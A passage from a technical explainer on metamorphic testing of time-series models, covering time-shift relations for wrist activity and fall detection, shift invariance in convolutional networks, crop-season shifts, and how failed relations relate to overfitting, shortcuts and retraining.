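The relation relies on activities lasting much longer than the shift. *Reducing Label Dependency in Human Activity Recognition with Wearables* (2025) uses the same idea in training, treating samples close together in time as similar because the type of activity changes relatively rarely. Even so, if the wearer switches activity every 30 seconds on average, and each window's label is the activity that fills most of it, a shift of 0.1 seconds changes the correct label for about one window in 300. This would use up a third of the 1% violation limit, so the tester should exclude windows that contain a change of activity.

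Falls need a narrower validity range. If samples are numbered 0 to 127 and the impact is at sample 100, shifting the contents 28 samples later moves the impact to position 128, just outside the window. A shift of 27 keeps the impact but cuts off everything after it. If an expert needs to see 10 samples before the impact and 20 after it, samples 90 to 120 must all stay in the window, so the contents can move up to 90 samples earlier but only 7 later. The 5-sample test is therefore valid in both directions for this window, but if the impact were at sample 105, only the earlier shift would be valid.

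The wrist software cuts the stream into windows that do not overlap, so a fall can begin anywhere in a window. By the same calculation, the 31 samples that the expert needs will be split between two windows in 30 of 128 cases, or 23%. No classifier that sees one window at a time can make up for this. If a new window started every 64 samples, one window would always contain all 31, but the model would have to run twice as often.

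### When the output should shift too

Some models label each sample instead of the whole window. Suppose such a model labels samples 0 to 99 "walking" and samples 100 to 127 "fall". If the window's contents move 5 samples later, the label should change at sample 105. A model that still changes it at sample 100 is wrong, but it would pass a relation that required identical output.

Let *g*(*x*)ₜ be the label at position *t*. The relation is:

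*g*(*S*ₖ(*x*))ₜ = *g*(*x*)ₜ₋ₖ

Mathematicians call this property equivariance, as opposed to invariance, where the output stays the same. The tester can compare only moments that appear in both windows. If the model uses the 10 samples on either side of each moment, the tester should also leave out moments near the edges, where some of those neighbours are missing. For a 5-sample shift, that leaves 103 of the 128 positions. An expert may also allow the boundary between two labels to be a sample or two off, since people can't mark the start of a fall exactly.

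### Why convolutional networks are sensitive to shifts

A convolutional network slides small filters along the record, each responding to a certain pattern. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) explains that these layers are equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts, their output shifts by the same amount. The sum of a filter's output over the whole window should therefore be the same wherever the pattern occurs, as long as it stays away from the edges.

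Most networks break this property by downsampling between layers, which means keeping only every second or fourth position. Downsampling saves computation and lets later layers cover a longer stretch of the record. The table follows a filter that responds at position 3 of a short sequence, and at position 2 after a shift. The blurred version comes from Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*

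| Step | Original | Sum | Shifted by one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's response | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| **Without blurring:** keep positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| **With blurring:** spread each response over five positions | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Keep positions 0, 2, 4 and 6 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
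| Subtract 5 and replace negative values with 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Without blurring, downsampling erases the response in the original but keeps it in the shifted copy. Blurring first makes the two sums equal. But networks also apply steps like the last one, which removes weak responses, and the difference returns. (Azulay and Weiss print 6 instead of 1 in that step, apparently because they did not subtract the 5, but the sums differ either way.)

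A network that halves the number of positions four times keeps every 16th position. Its output is guaranteed to stay the same only if the shift is a multiple of 16 samples, and only away from the edges. A tester who tried only a shift of 16 samples could therefore miss changes in the output that other shifts cause. For this reason, the wrist relation covers every shift from 1 to 5 in both directions.

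Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on 1,000 photographs and six networks that were standard at the time, using two main ways to shift a photograph by one pixel. Moving the crop within a larger photograph changed the predicted class in 5% to 14% of cases. Shrinking the photograph and moving it across a black background changed the class in 11% to 29%. Most of the difference seems to come from the shrinking, because the rate fell to about 10% when the embedded photograph was close to the size used in training. The networks were also much more stable on photographs that resembled their training data.

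### Remedies and results for time series

Blurring before downsampling is the best-known remedy, but Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift against a black background still changed about 15% of predictions. Removing all downsampling made a network for small images fully invariant at similar accuracy, but doing the same for large images takes far more computation. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes choosing which positions to keep by the strength of their responses. In the short sequence above, this method would keep the odd positions of the original and the even positions of the shifted copy, so both would retain the 1.

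Work on shift invariance has continued, mainly on images. Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, report that their network predicted the same class after every shift on three sets of small images. In sound recognition, *Improving Sound Event Classification by Increasing Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) changed how a network downsamples, and the share of predictions that stayed the same after the smallest time shift rose from 82.0% to 92.5%.

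The most extensive results for time series come from Demirel and Holz (2025), in *Shifting the Paradigm*. They measured shift consistency, which is how often a model gives the same output for two randomly shifted copies of a record:

| Task | No remedy | Altered copies in training | Blurring | Adaptive choice of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, from a phone | 94.1% | 96.6% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
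| Step count, from the wrist | 54.3% | 61.0% | 59.8% | 45.5% |
| Heart rate, from an optical sensor (DaLiA data) | 32.1% | 52.8% | 38.7% | 44.3% |
| Severity of lung disease, from sounds | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% | – |

The heart-rate figures look especially bad partly because there are many possible outputs, so even a small change in the estimate can count as inconsistent. But shifts of 10 to 100 milliseconds could also move the estimate by more than 80 beats per minute, although the rhythm in the record was the same.

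A model can give consistent outputs under time shifts and still be wrong. The lung-sound model without a remedy was 99.1% consistent but only 25.2% accurate, compared with about 20% for guessing among the five severity levels. Requiring the model to classify the source input correctly would remove about three quarters of those tests.

Demirel and Holz reached 100% consistency by moving each record to a standard position before classifying it. Any record can be written as a sum of waves. Their method takes the wave that completes one cycle per window and shifts the whole record until this wave is at a chosen point in its cycle, so all circular shifts of a record become identical. On the phone data, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.7%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs.

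However, the guarantee covers only circular shifts. When a real window moves, old readings leave and new ones enter, so the original and shifted windows no longer contain the same readings. An engineer using this method still needs to test it on windows cut from the recording at shifted positions.

Maruyama's results also depend on wrapping. The tests applied circular shifts of up to 18 samples, random rotations and gain changes together to windows of 128 samples. A network with zero padding in its layers had a macro-F1 of 0.12, and the same network with wrapped padding had 0.42. A third design, built to handle all three changes, reached 0.73. Wrapped padding matches the test's circular shifts, so its advantage might be smaller on real time shifts.

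A companion study, *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition* (Maruyama, 2025), describes each window by the strengths of its component waves, which a circular shift does not change. Average accuracy under the three combined changes rose from 17.7% to 64.2%. Every improved version used these strengths, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from tolerance to time shifts.

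### Seasonal shifts in crops

Timing often helps identify a crop. The satellite study described earlier required predictions to stay the same after a shift of seven days, but a much longer shift could make one crop's growth curve look like another's. In *TimeMatch*, Nyborg, Pelletier and colleagues (2021) give the example of spring and winter barley, which a model can confuse when it is applied to a region with a different climate. They argue against making models fully invariant to time shifts, because timing may be the main feature that separates two crops.

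Their method estimates the shift between regions instead:

1. Train a model in a region where the crops are known.
2. Give it unlabelled series from the new region, with the dates moved by various numbers of days.
3. Choose the shift at which its predictions are confident and spread over many crops. Confidence alone would not be enough, because a model could confidently assign every field to the same crop.
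4. Use the model's predictions at that shift as provisional labels, retrain it for the new region, and repeat the estimate as it adapts.

Across five transfers between European regions, the method outperformed its competitors by 11% in average F1 score. A tester can also use the estimated shifts to gauge how large a seasonal change the model has to handle.

The other approach is to replace the calendar with a clock that follows the crop. Plants develop faster in warm weather, so agronomists add up growing degree days. Each day contributes:

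max(0, (highest temperature + lowest temperature)/2 − base temperature)

A growth stage that needs 480 degree days above a base of 0 °C arrives on day 60 if the average temperature is 8 °C, and on day 48 if it is 10 °C. The dates differ by 12 days, but the accumulated temperature is the same. Spring and winter barley can still differ in the accumulated temperature at which they reach a stage, so a model can cope with a warm year without ignoring timing.

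*Generalized Classification of Satellite Image Time Series with Thermal Positional Encoding* (2022) gave a network accumulated temperature instead of the date. Nyborg covers both approaches in the thesis *Deep Learning for Remote Sensing in Precision Agriculture* (2022) and considers this one more practical because it needs no retraining for each new region.

Turkoglu, Ledain and Aasen (2025), in *Model-Agnostic, Temperature-Informed Sampling Enhances Cross-Year Crop Mapping with Deep Learning*, used temperature to choose the images instead. They divided the season into 24 intervals with equal accumulated temperature and took the least cloudy image from each. They trained on one year of Swiss data and tested on another, for all six combinations of 2021, 2022 and 2023. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

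| How the model receives time | Average accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Images at fixed calendar dates | 71.2% | 0.051 |
| Same images, with accumulated temperature in place of the date | 71.3% | 0.077 |
| Least cloudy image in each calendar interval | 75.4% | 0.063 |
| Least cloudy image in each temperature interval | 77.0% | 0.011 |

The new method was 5.8 percentage points better than fixed dates, but 4.2 of those points came from avoiding clouds and only 1.6 from using temperature. Using temperature more clearly improved calibration. Replacing the date with temperature inside the network barely helped on average, perhaps because this network relied mainly on the order of the images. With a tenth of the training data, the new method beat the fixed-date model trained on all the data.

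These tests used real data from other years, so they also include differences in weather and sensor calibration. Moving the dates of the 2021 series by a week would test only the seasonal shift. If the model uses temperature, the tester also has to move the temperature record. Otherwise the test could pair early ripening with a cold spring, which is a different and less plausible case.

### Faster and slower events

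Testers usually change speed by slicing or warping. Slicing stretches part of a window to full length. For example, stretching 116 samples to 128 makes a movement last 10% longer. To make a movement 10% faster, the tester takes 141 samples from the longer recording around the window and squeezes them into 128. Warping speeds up or slows down only part of the window, as when someone hesitates mid-stride.

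Neither method is quite realistic for an accelerometer. If the wearer's arm follows the same path but takes 10% longer, its accelerations fall by a factor of 1.1², or about 17%, so stretching the record alone leaves them too high. The tester should also reduce the part of the signal that comes from movement, but not the part that comes from gravity.

The validity range depends on the speed of the original window. Suppose the walkers in the recordings take between 1.6 and 2.2 steps a second. A window at 2.0 steps a second can be made up to 10% faster or 20% slower without leaving that range, but a window at 2.2 can't be made any faster.

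A heart-rate model needs a different relation because it measures speed. Moving the window by 0.1 seconds should leave an estimate of 60 beats per minute almost unchanged, while speeding up the record by 10% should raise it to 66. The second test would reveal a model that passes the first only because it ignores the pulse.

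## What does a failed relation reveal about overfitting and robustness?

In an earlier example, a small gap in the data changed the wrist model's answer from right to wrong in 45 of 900 windows. At least five causes could produce these failures, and they need different repairs, but the count doesn't show which cause is responsible. An engineer might suspect overfitting, since a model that reacts to trivial details seems to have memorized its training data.

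### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Possible cause | Check | Result if this is the cause | Result if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | Experts label the failed pairs blind, mixed with pairs that passed | They give the changed window another class or cannot classify it | They give both windows the same class |
| Fault in the preprocessing or code | Replay both inputs and inspect the data after each step | One step returns wrong values, and correcting it removes failures without retraining | Every step meets its specification |
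| Overfitting | Compare violation rates on training and held-out windows with similar scores | The rates differ, and accuracy is clearly higher on the training windows | The rates are about the same |
| Shortcut | Remove the suspected feature, or add it to windows of another class | The answer follows the feature | The answer follows the activity |
| No such changes in the training data | Retrain with changed windows, and separately with as many extra unchanged ones | Only the changed windows reduce the failures | Both help equally, or neither helps |

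The checks run roughly from least to most effort, and retraining should come last because it can hide the other causes. For example, if a bug in the receiving software fills gaps with zeros, a model retrained on such windows may learn to tolerate the zeros and pass the test, but the bug would still affect every other program that uses the data.

The failures can also have more than one cause. Experts might reject 5 of the 45 failures because the gap removed the evidence, and correcting the gap-filling code might fix another 25. The remaining 15 failures in 895 tests give a violation rate of 1.7%, still above the 1% limit. This rate is slightly too low if some of the 855 passed tests were also invalid, so the experts should review a random sample of those too.

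Experts should look at the changed input before they discuss the expected output. In the manual checks reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, defective changes to the input were the most common source of false alarms. It also helps to look for conditions that the failures share. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) uses association rule mining, which searches data for conditions that tend to occur together, to suggest whether a violation comes from a bug or from a relation that doesn't suit certain inputs. If the wrist model failed only when the gap was close to a change of activity, the validity range would probably be too wide.

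The simplest replay runs the same input twice, which *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) includes as an "identity" relation. The engineer then compares the source and follow-up inputs after each processing step. If samples 61 to 65 are lost, only those samples should differ after the gap is filled. After smoothing over five readings, samples 59 to 67 may differ. If a sample far from the gap differs, the engineer should find the step that spread the change. The cause may be a legitimate operation, such as dividing the window by its standard deviation, or a bug, such as an indexing error.

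### Why the overfitting check needs equal scores

A model usually gives higher scores to its training windows than to new ones, and a window with a high score tends to survive a small change. Comparing the overall violation rates can therefore mislead, as these made-up results for correctly classified windows show:

| Score of the right class | Training windows | Violation rate | Held-out windows | Violation rate |
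|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100 | 10% | 300 | 10% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 4% | 300 | 4% |
| Above 0.9 | 1,600 | 1% | 300 | 1% |
| All | 2,000 | 1.9% | 900 | 5.0% |

Overall, the relation fails more than twice as often on held-out windows as on training windows, but it fails equally often on windows with the same score. The model is therefore no more fragile near new windows than near training windows with the same score. Its higher scores on the training data may still result from overfitting, but comparing training and held-out accuracy would be a more direct way to check.

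A tester's conclusion could depend on which score is used to match windows. In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues pasted extra objects into photographs and checked whether a model still detected the original ones. Objects with high scores, which combined the predicted probability with the accuracy of the location, seldom failed this check. But objects with low uncertainty, measured by how much repeated predictions varied, failed more often than those with high uncertainty.

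If the rates still differ at equal scores, the difference can be in either direction. A model will fail less often on changed training windows if it has memorized each window together with a wide region around it. It will fail more often on them if it has memorized only the exact values, because even a slight change then makes a training window as difficult as a new one.

### Overfitting and fragility are different defects

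A model can generalize well and still be fragile. Held-out accuracy measures performance on records that resemble the training data, and those records may never contain the change whose effect a violation rate measures. Suppose the wrist device has a spare input channel that reads exactly zero in every recording. Standard training adjusts a weight in proportion to its input, so the weights on this channel stay at their random starting values. They don't affect accuracy on training or held-out data, but if interference later puts a signal on the channel, they can change the model's answer.

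An overfitted model can also pass. Suppose a model trained on three people distinguishes sitting from walking by average forearm angle. It misclassifies many windows from other people, but noise barely shifts an average, so its answers rarely change. The correctness prerequisite removes its mistakes from the test, and nearly all the remaining windows pass.

### Two attempts to detect overfitting with perturbations

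In 2019 two groups proposed ways to detect overfitting by perturbing data, though neither simply counted violated relations. In *Perturbed Model Validation*, Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2019) flipped 5% to 50% of the training labels in steps of 5 percentage points, retrained the model at each step, and measured how fast accuracy on the altered training data fell.

Suppose there are two classes and 10% of the labels are false. A method that learns the true pattern disagrees with the false labels, so its training accuracy falls from 100% to about 90%. If we plot accuracy against the share of false labels, the slope is 1 (ignoring the minus sign). A method that memorizes the labels stays at 100%, so its slope is 0. A method too simple for the pattern has low accuracy throughout, so its slope is also small. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the memorizing case with a decision tree of unlimited depth,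 whose training accuracy stayed at 100% on three data sets however many labels they flipped.

However, a model that can memorize false labels may still predict well. In one experiment, the points of one class formed a circle around the other. A random forest had a slope of only 0.13, a sign of overfitting under this method, but it classified every held-out point correctly. The method evaluates a training procedure rather than a finished model, so it cannot explain why a particular wrist model failed. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2023) present the later journal version, *Model validation using mutated training labels*, as an exploratory study.

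Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) made the other proposal in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail. They wanted to know whether image classifiers had overfitted to a popular test set after years of reuse. They shifted each correctly classified photograph by up to five pixels in each direction, looking for a shift that caused an error. Then they weighted the errors to correct for having searched for them.

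A row of 100 pictures, each shifted one pixel from the last, illustrates the weighting. Suppose a model gets every tenth picture wrong. If the tester moves each correctly classified picture onto a wrong neighbour where there is one, 30 pictures are now wrong instead of 10. But each wrong position now holds three pictures, so each counts as a third of an error and the weighted error rate is still 10%. The raw failure rate tripled although the model had not overfitted.

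If the model has memorized the test pictures, its ordinary error rate on them is zero. It still misclassifies some of their unseen neighbours, so the weighted error rate stays above zero, and the difference between the two rates reveals the memorization.

The method detected with 99.9994% confidence that VGG16, a standard network, depended on its training data when tested on all 1.27 million ImageNet training photographs. This worked only when the researchers chose the shift that produced the most confident error. The smallest harmful shifts and random shifts did not reveal the dependence, even though the network had trained on these photographs. Ordinary metamorphic tests with random shifts are therefore unlikely to detect overfitting.

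The method found no overfitting to the ImageNet test set in VGG16 or in 120 separately trained copies of another network. This is weak evidence that there was none, because at a similar sample size the method did not detect dependence on the training data either.

### A later test on networks with known overfitting

Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner (2022), in *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise*, compared several such methods on 16 networks they built to classify small photographs, eight of the VGG design and eight of the ResNet design. They varied the overfitting by changing the number of training images, the size of the network, and the use of regularization, a group of techniques that discourage a model from fitting details too closely.

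They then altered the training images with increasing strength and recorded the largest drop in accuracy between one strength and the next. The table lists the VGG networks from the least to the most overfitted, judged by the gap between training and validation accuracy. The last column gives the slope from *Perturbed Model Validation*.

| Training images | Regularized | Accuracy gap, points | Largest drop, shifts and rotations | Largest drop, Gaussian noise | Slope with false labels |
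|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | Yes | 7 | 26 | 53 | 0.94 |
| 45,000 | Yes | 10 | 29 | 31 | 1.05 |
| 45,000 | No | 23 | 61 | 24 | 1.42 |
| 45,000 | No | 29 | 59 | 30 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | Yes | 31 | 51 | 32 | 1.08 |
| 5,000 | Yes | 42 | 50 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | No | 46 | 73 | 30 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | No | 54 | 84 | 12 | 0.00 |

Under Gaussian noise, the least overfitted network had the largest drop, and the most overfitted had the second smallest. The rank correlation between the accuracy gap and the drop is −0.60 for the VGG networks and −0.17 for the ResNets. With only eight networks of each design, neither is clearly different from zero. A set of common corruptions, such as blur and simulated weather, didn't reliably separate the networks either. An attack that used the network's gradients separated the ResNets but not the VGG networks.

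Shifts and rotations did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for both designs. This is partly because the regularized networks had seen shifted images in training and the others had not. But even among networks with the same regularization, every network trained on 5,000 images had a larger drop than every network trained on 45,000, for both designs. Too little training data therefore seems to make a network more sensitive to shifts and rotations.

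The slope method missed three overfitted VGG networks, whose slopes were about 1 or higher despite gaps of 23 to 42 points. In two of them, regularization probably kept the network from memorizing false labels but did not make up for the shortage of images. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried to improve the method by measuring accuracy on the original labels instead, but this version gave its worst score to the VGG network with the second smallest gap.

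They also tested an older network, LeNet, which they had not designed to overfit. On handwritten digits, its accuracy gap was only 0.6 points, but shifts and rotations caused a drop of 58 points between neighbouring strengths. On photographs, its gap was 43 points and its largest drop was 52. LeNet was therefore at least as fragile on digits, where it generalized almost perfectly, as on photographs.

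For the wrist model, failing under added noise is therefore almost no evidence of overfitting. Failing under time shifts is somewhat stronger evidence, but only when the model is compared with others trained in the same way. The gap between training and held-out accuracy is still a simpler first check if the held-out windows come from other wearers. Recent work mostly uses perturbations for a more modest purpose. For example, *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) perturbs the validation data to choose between clinical models that perform about equally well.

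### Shortcuts in a single reading

A model can rely on a shortcut and still pass the accuracy check. If a researcher tapped the wrist sensor at the start of every staged fall, each fall window would begin with a spike. Held-out windows from the same sessions would contain the spike too, so a model that detects only the tap would score well on them.

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, showed how easily this can happen. They took GunPoint, a public data set with two classes of hand movement, and added a small spike at one fixed position to every training record of one class. When they retrained a network on this data, its accuracy on the unaltered test data fell from 90% to 49%.

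An accuracy of 49% is about what a two-class model would score by always giving the same answer. The model probably did this, since no test record contained the spike. The spike clearly affected at least 24 of the 40 data sets that Ibarra and colleagues tried.

Like the excessively invariant models described earlier, such a model can pass must-hold tests for the wrong reason. Its failures depend on whether the test disturbs the spike:

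| Test | Result for a model that relies on a spike in the first reading |
|---|---|
| Add slight noise to a record without the spike | Passes, because the answer remains the other class |
| Add the spike to a record of the other class | Fails, because the answer changes to the class with the spike |
| Remove the spike from a record that has it | Fails |
| Start the window one sample later | Fails, because the spike is no longer in the window |

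Without the second and third tests, an engineer might interpret the failure in the last row as ordinary sensitivity to time shifts and add shifted windows to the training data.

To find a shortcut that nobody suspects, Ibarra and colleagues calculate how strongly each reading affects the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. For each class they average this effect over all the records, with its sign, and take the absolute value at each time. The score is the largest of these values divided by their sum. It is high when a single moment dominates:

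score = max over *t* of δₜ / sum over *t* of δₜ

Here δₜ is the absolute average effect of the reading at time *t*. With a threshold of 0.15, the method found the altered class in 19 of the 24 altered data sets but wrongly flagged the unaltered class in 4 of them. It raised no false alarms on the original data.

The threshold is probably fitted too closely to these examples, because the highest score on unaltered data was 0.146, just below the threshold. That score came from records of only 24 readings. A perfectly even spread gives 0.042 for records of that length but 0.001 for records of 900 readings, so a single threshold is much stricter for short records than for long ones. The method also looks for a shortcut at one fixed moment, so it would probably miss a tap whose position varies.

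When the engineer does suspect a feature, removing it is a more direct test. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained sound classifiers on recordings that paired a target sound with an unrelated one, then tested each classifier with and without the unrelated sound. Classifiers for four pairs, including birds with wind and cars with male speech, did better when the unrelated sound was present. A classifier trained on dogs with a ticking clock did not, so a model does not learn every possible shortcut in its training data.

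Removing a feature can also damage the record, so the tester should remove a piece of the same size elsewhere for comparison. If nobody knows which feature to remove, the tester can try many. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in encrypted network traffic, describes an earlier method for images that removes one frequency band at a time. A drop in accuracy shows that the model uses the removed band, but an expert has to decide whether it should. For example, footsteps repeat about twice a second, so a walking detector has good reason to use that frequency.

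Patterns among the failures can suggest a shortcut but can't prove one. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) analysed 2,320 verified failures and found that nouns were the most frequent trigger in all four kinds of model. It interprets some of the failure patterns as shortcut learning, but nouns carry much of a text's meaning, so even a sound model would depend on them.

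### How many real faults do relations find?

In *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*, Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) tested a program that a company was already using to predict computer outages. One part calculates correlations between measurements such as memory use, and the other trains a neural network to forecast them. The developers had checked the forecasts against validation data. Testing with nineteen relations, ten for the first part and nine for the second, revealed eight previously unknown issues, four in each part.

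Some failures involved the kinds of change discussed here. The correlation part failed relations about missing values and outliers, and the forecaster failed relations about out-of-order records and small changes that greatly alter the forecast. But the paper does not describe the eight issues individually, so it is unclear how many were coding errors. The missing-values relation is also too strict. It requires exactly the same correlation after a few values are removed, but a correct program that leaves out the incomplete pairs would usually return a slightly different number.

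Dwarakanath and colleagues also planted 44 faults in a similar forecaster of their own. Three relations involving rescaled and shortened data detected 29 of them (66%). None of these three had found a problem in the company's program, where three other forecasting relations failed. The detection rate for planted faults was therefore a poor guide to which relations would be useful in practice.

The 66% may also be too high. To allow for random differences between training runs, the researchers trained the unchanged program ten times and calculated a 95% confidence interval for one forecast, from 63.4 to 81.6. A result outside this range would count as a bug. But the interval is for the average of the ten runs, not for a single run. Two of the ten runs fell outside it, at 33.3 and 83.2, so the unchanged program would have failed the test both times.

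Saha and Kanewala's low detection rate for *k*-nearest neighbours, 14.8% of 709 planted faults, also needs caution. They also report rates of 43.6% and 35.1% for 100 faults from each of two fault-generating tools. The second tool supplied exactly 100 of the 709 faults. If the relations caught about 35 of those, they caught only 70 of the 609 from the first tool, or 11%. A random sample of 100 from those 609 would almost never give 43.6%, so the rates must have been counted in different ways.

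When Saha and Kanewala increased the test data sets from 30 to 200 samples, the detection rate of most relations did not change. Using more varied relations is a better use of effort than enlarging the data sets. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* likewise reports that no relation made all the others redundant.

These rates don't measure how many faults a noise, dropped-data or time-shift test would find in a finished sensor model, because most of the planted faults were in programs that train a model or prepare its data, and most of the relations changed the training data.

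### Does retraining on failed cases repair the model?

The obvious response to a failed relation is to add the failed inputs, correctly labeled, to the training data and retrain the model. The satellite study did this for two of its relations, and the violation rate fell. But a lower rate on the same test could mean either that the model has become more robust or that it has learned to recognize the particular changes used in the test.

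In their object-detection study, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of making new training images. They pasted extra objects either at places where earlier insertions had caused failures or at random places. Before retraining, the average failure rate was 14.2%. After retraining, the results were:

| Objects added per image | Random places: failure rate | Random places: objects that failed more often | Failure places: failure rate | Failure places: objects that failed more often |
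|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 39% | 13.3% | 33% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 40% | 12.5% | 31% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 38% | 10.3% | 26% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 33% | 10.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 36% | 11.4% | 32% |

The random placements are a useful control because they show that adding altered images did little good by itself and sometimes did harm. Inserting objects where earlier tests had failed reduced the failure rate by more than a quarter at best, but even then about 26% of the objects failed more often than before. Wang and colleagues call these new failures overfitting, although the term usually refers to poor results on new data. The second round of tests used the same kind of insertion as the retraining, and apparently the same images, so it cannot show whether the model became more robust in general.

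There is some evidence that training a network on altered examples improves more than its performance on the metamorphic test. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on handwritten digits and then replaced a small share of the training images with altered copies of others. Each of five alterations (rotation, shift, scaling, mirroring and distortion) made the network significantly more accurate on new digits.

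These new digits were unaltered, so the network hadn't merely learned to recognize the changes. But Chen and colleagues report only statistical significance, not the size of the gains. The number of training images and the share of altered copies also differ between changes. If the researchers tried several settings for each change and reported the best, the weakest result, with a *p*-value of 0.042, could easily be due to chance. They did not test whether training with one change helped with another.

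### Holding back changes as well as records

To separate a repair from a memorized test, the engineer has to keep some wearers, some magnitudes and some kinds of change out of the retraining. For the wrist model, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Set aside 20 wearers for the final test. None of their windows may supply failed cases for retraining.
2. Retrain with noise and with gaps of one to three samples, filled in the usual way. Hold back gaps of five samples and all time shifts.
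3. Train a comparison model with the same number of additional unchanged windows, because more data alone may help.
4. Train each version several times from different random starting weights.
5. Test every version on the new wearers, with the changes used in retraining, the held-back changes and no change at all. Include must-change tests to detect excessive invariance.

The table shows made-up failure rates for the comparison model and for two possible outcomes of retraining:

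| Test on new wearers | Extra unchanged windows | Gap handling repaired | Test learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps of 3 samples, used in retraining | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Gaps of 5 samples, held back | 5% | 1% | 4.5% |
| Time shifts of 5 samples, held back | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Constant gravity in place of walking, still "walking" | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Errors on unchanged windows | 10% | 10% | 12% |

Only the results for held-back gaps, constant gravity and unchanged windows distinguish the two outcomes. The engineer can claim better robustness to gaps, but not in general, because the rate for time shifts didn't change. That unchanged rate isn't evidence that the repair failed, since a model may handle gaps and shifts in different ways.

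The number of wearers limits how small an improvement the experiment can detect. By the earlier calculation for 900 windows from 20 wearers, the confidence interval is 3.0–8.2% for a violation rate of 5% and 0.3–3.0% for a rate of 1%, so the two intervals barely avoid overlapping. Detecting a fall from 3% to 2% would require many more wearers, although comparing the models window by window would help.

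The held-back changes also become less useful as a test once the engineer acts on their results. If the engineer sees that the classifier still fails on five-sample gaps, adjusts the training and tests again, those gaps have influenced the model even though they were never in the training data. The final test therefore needs wearers and changes that were not used in any earlier round.
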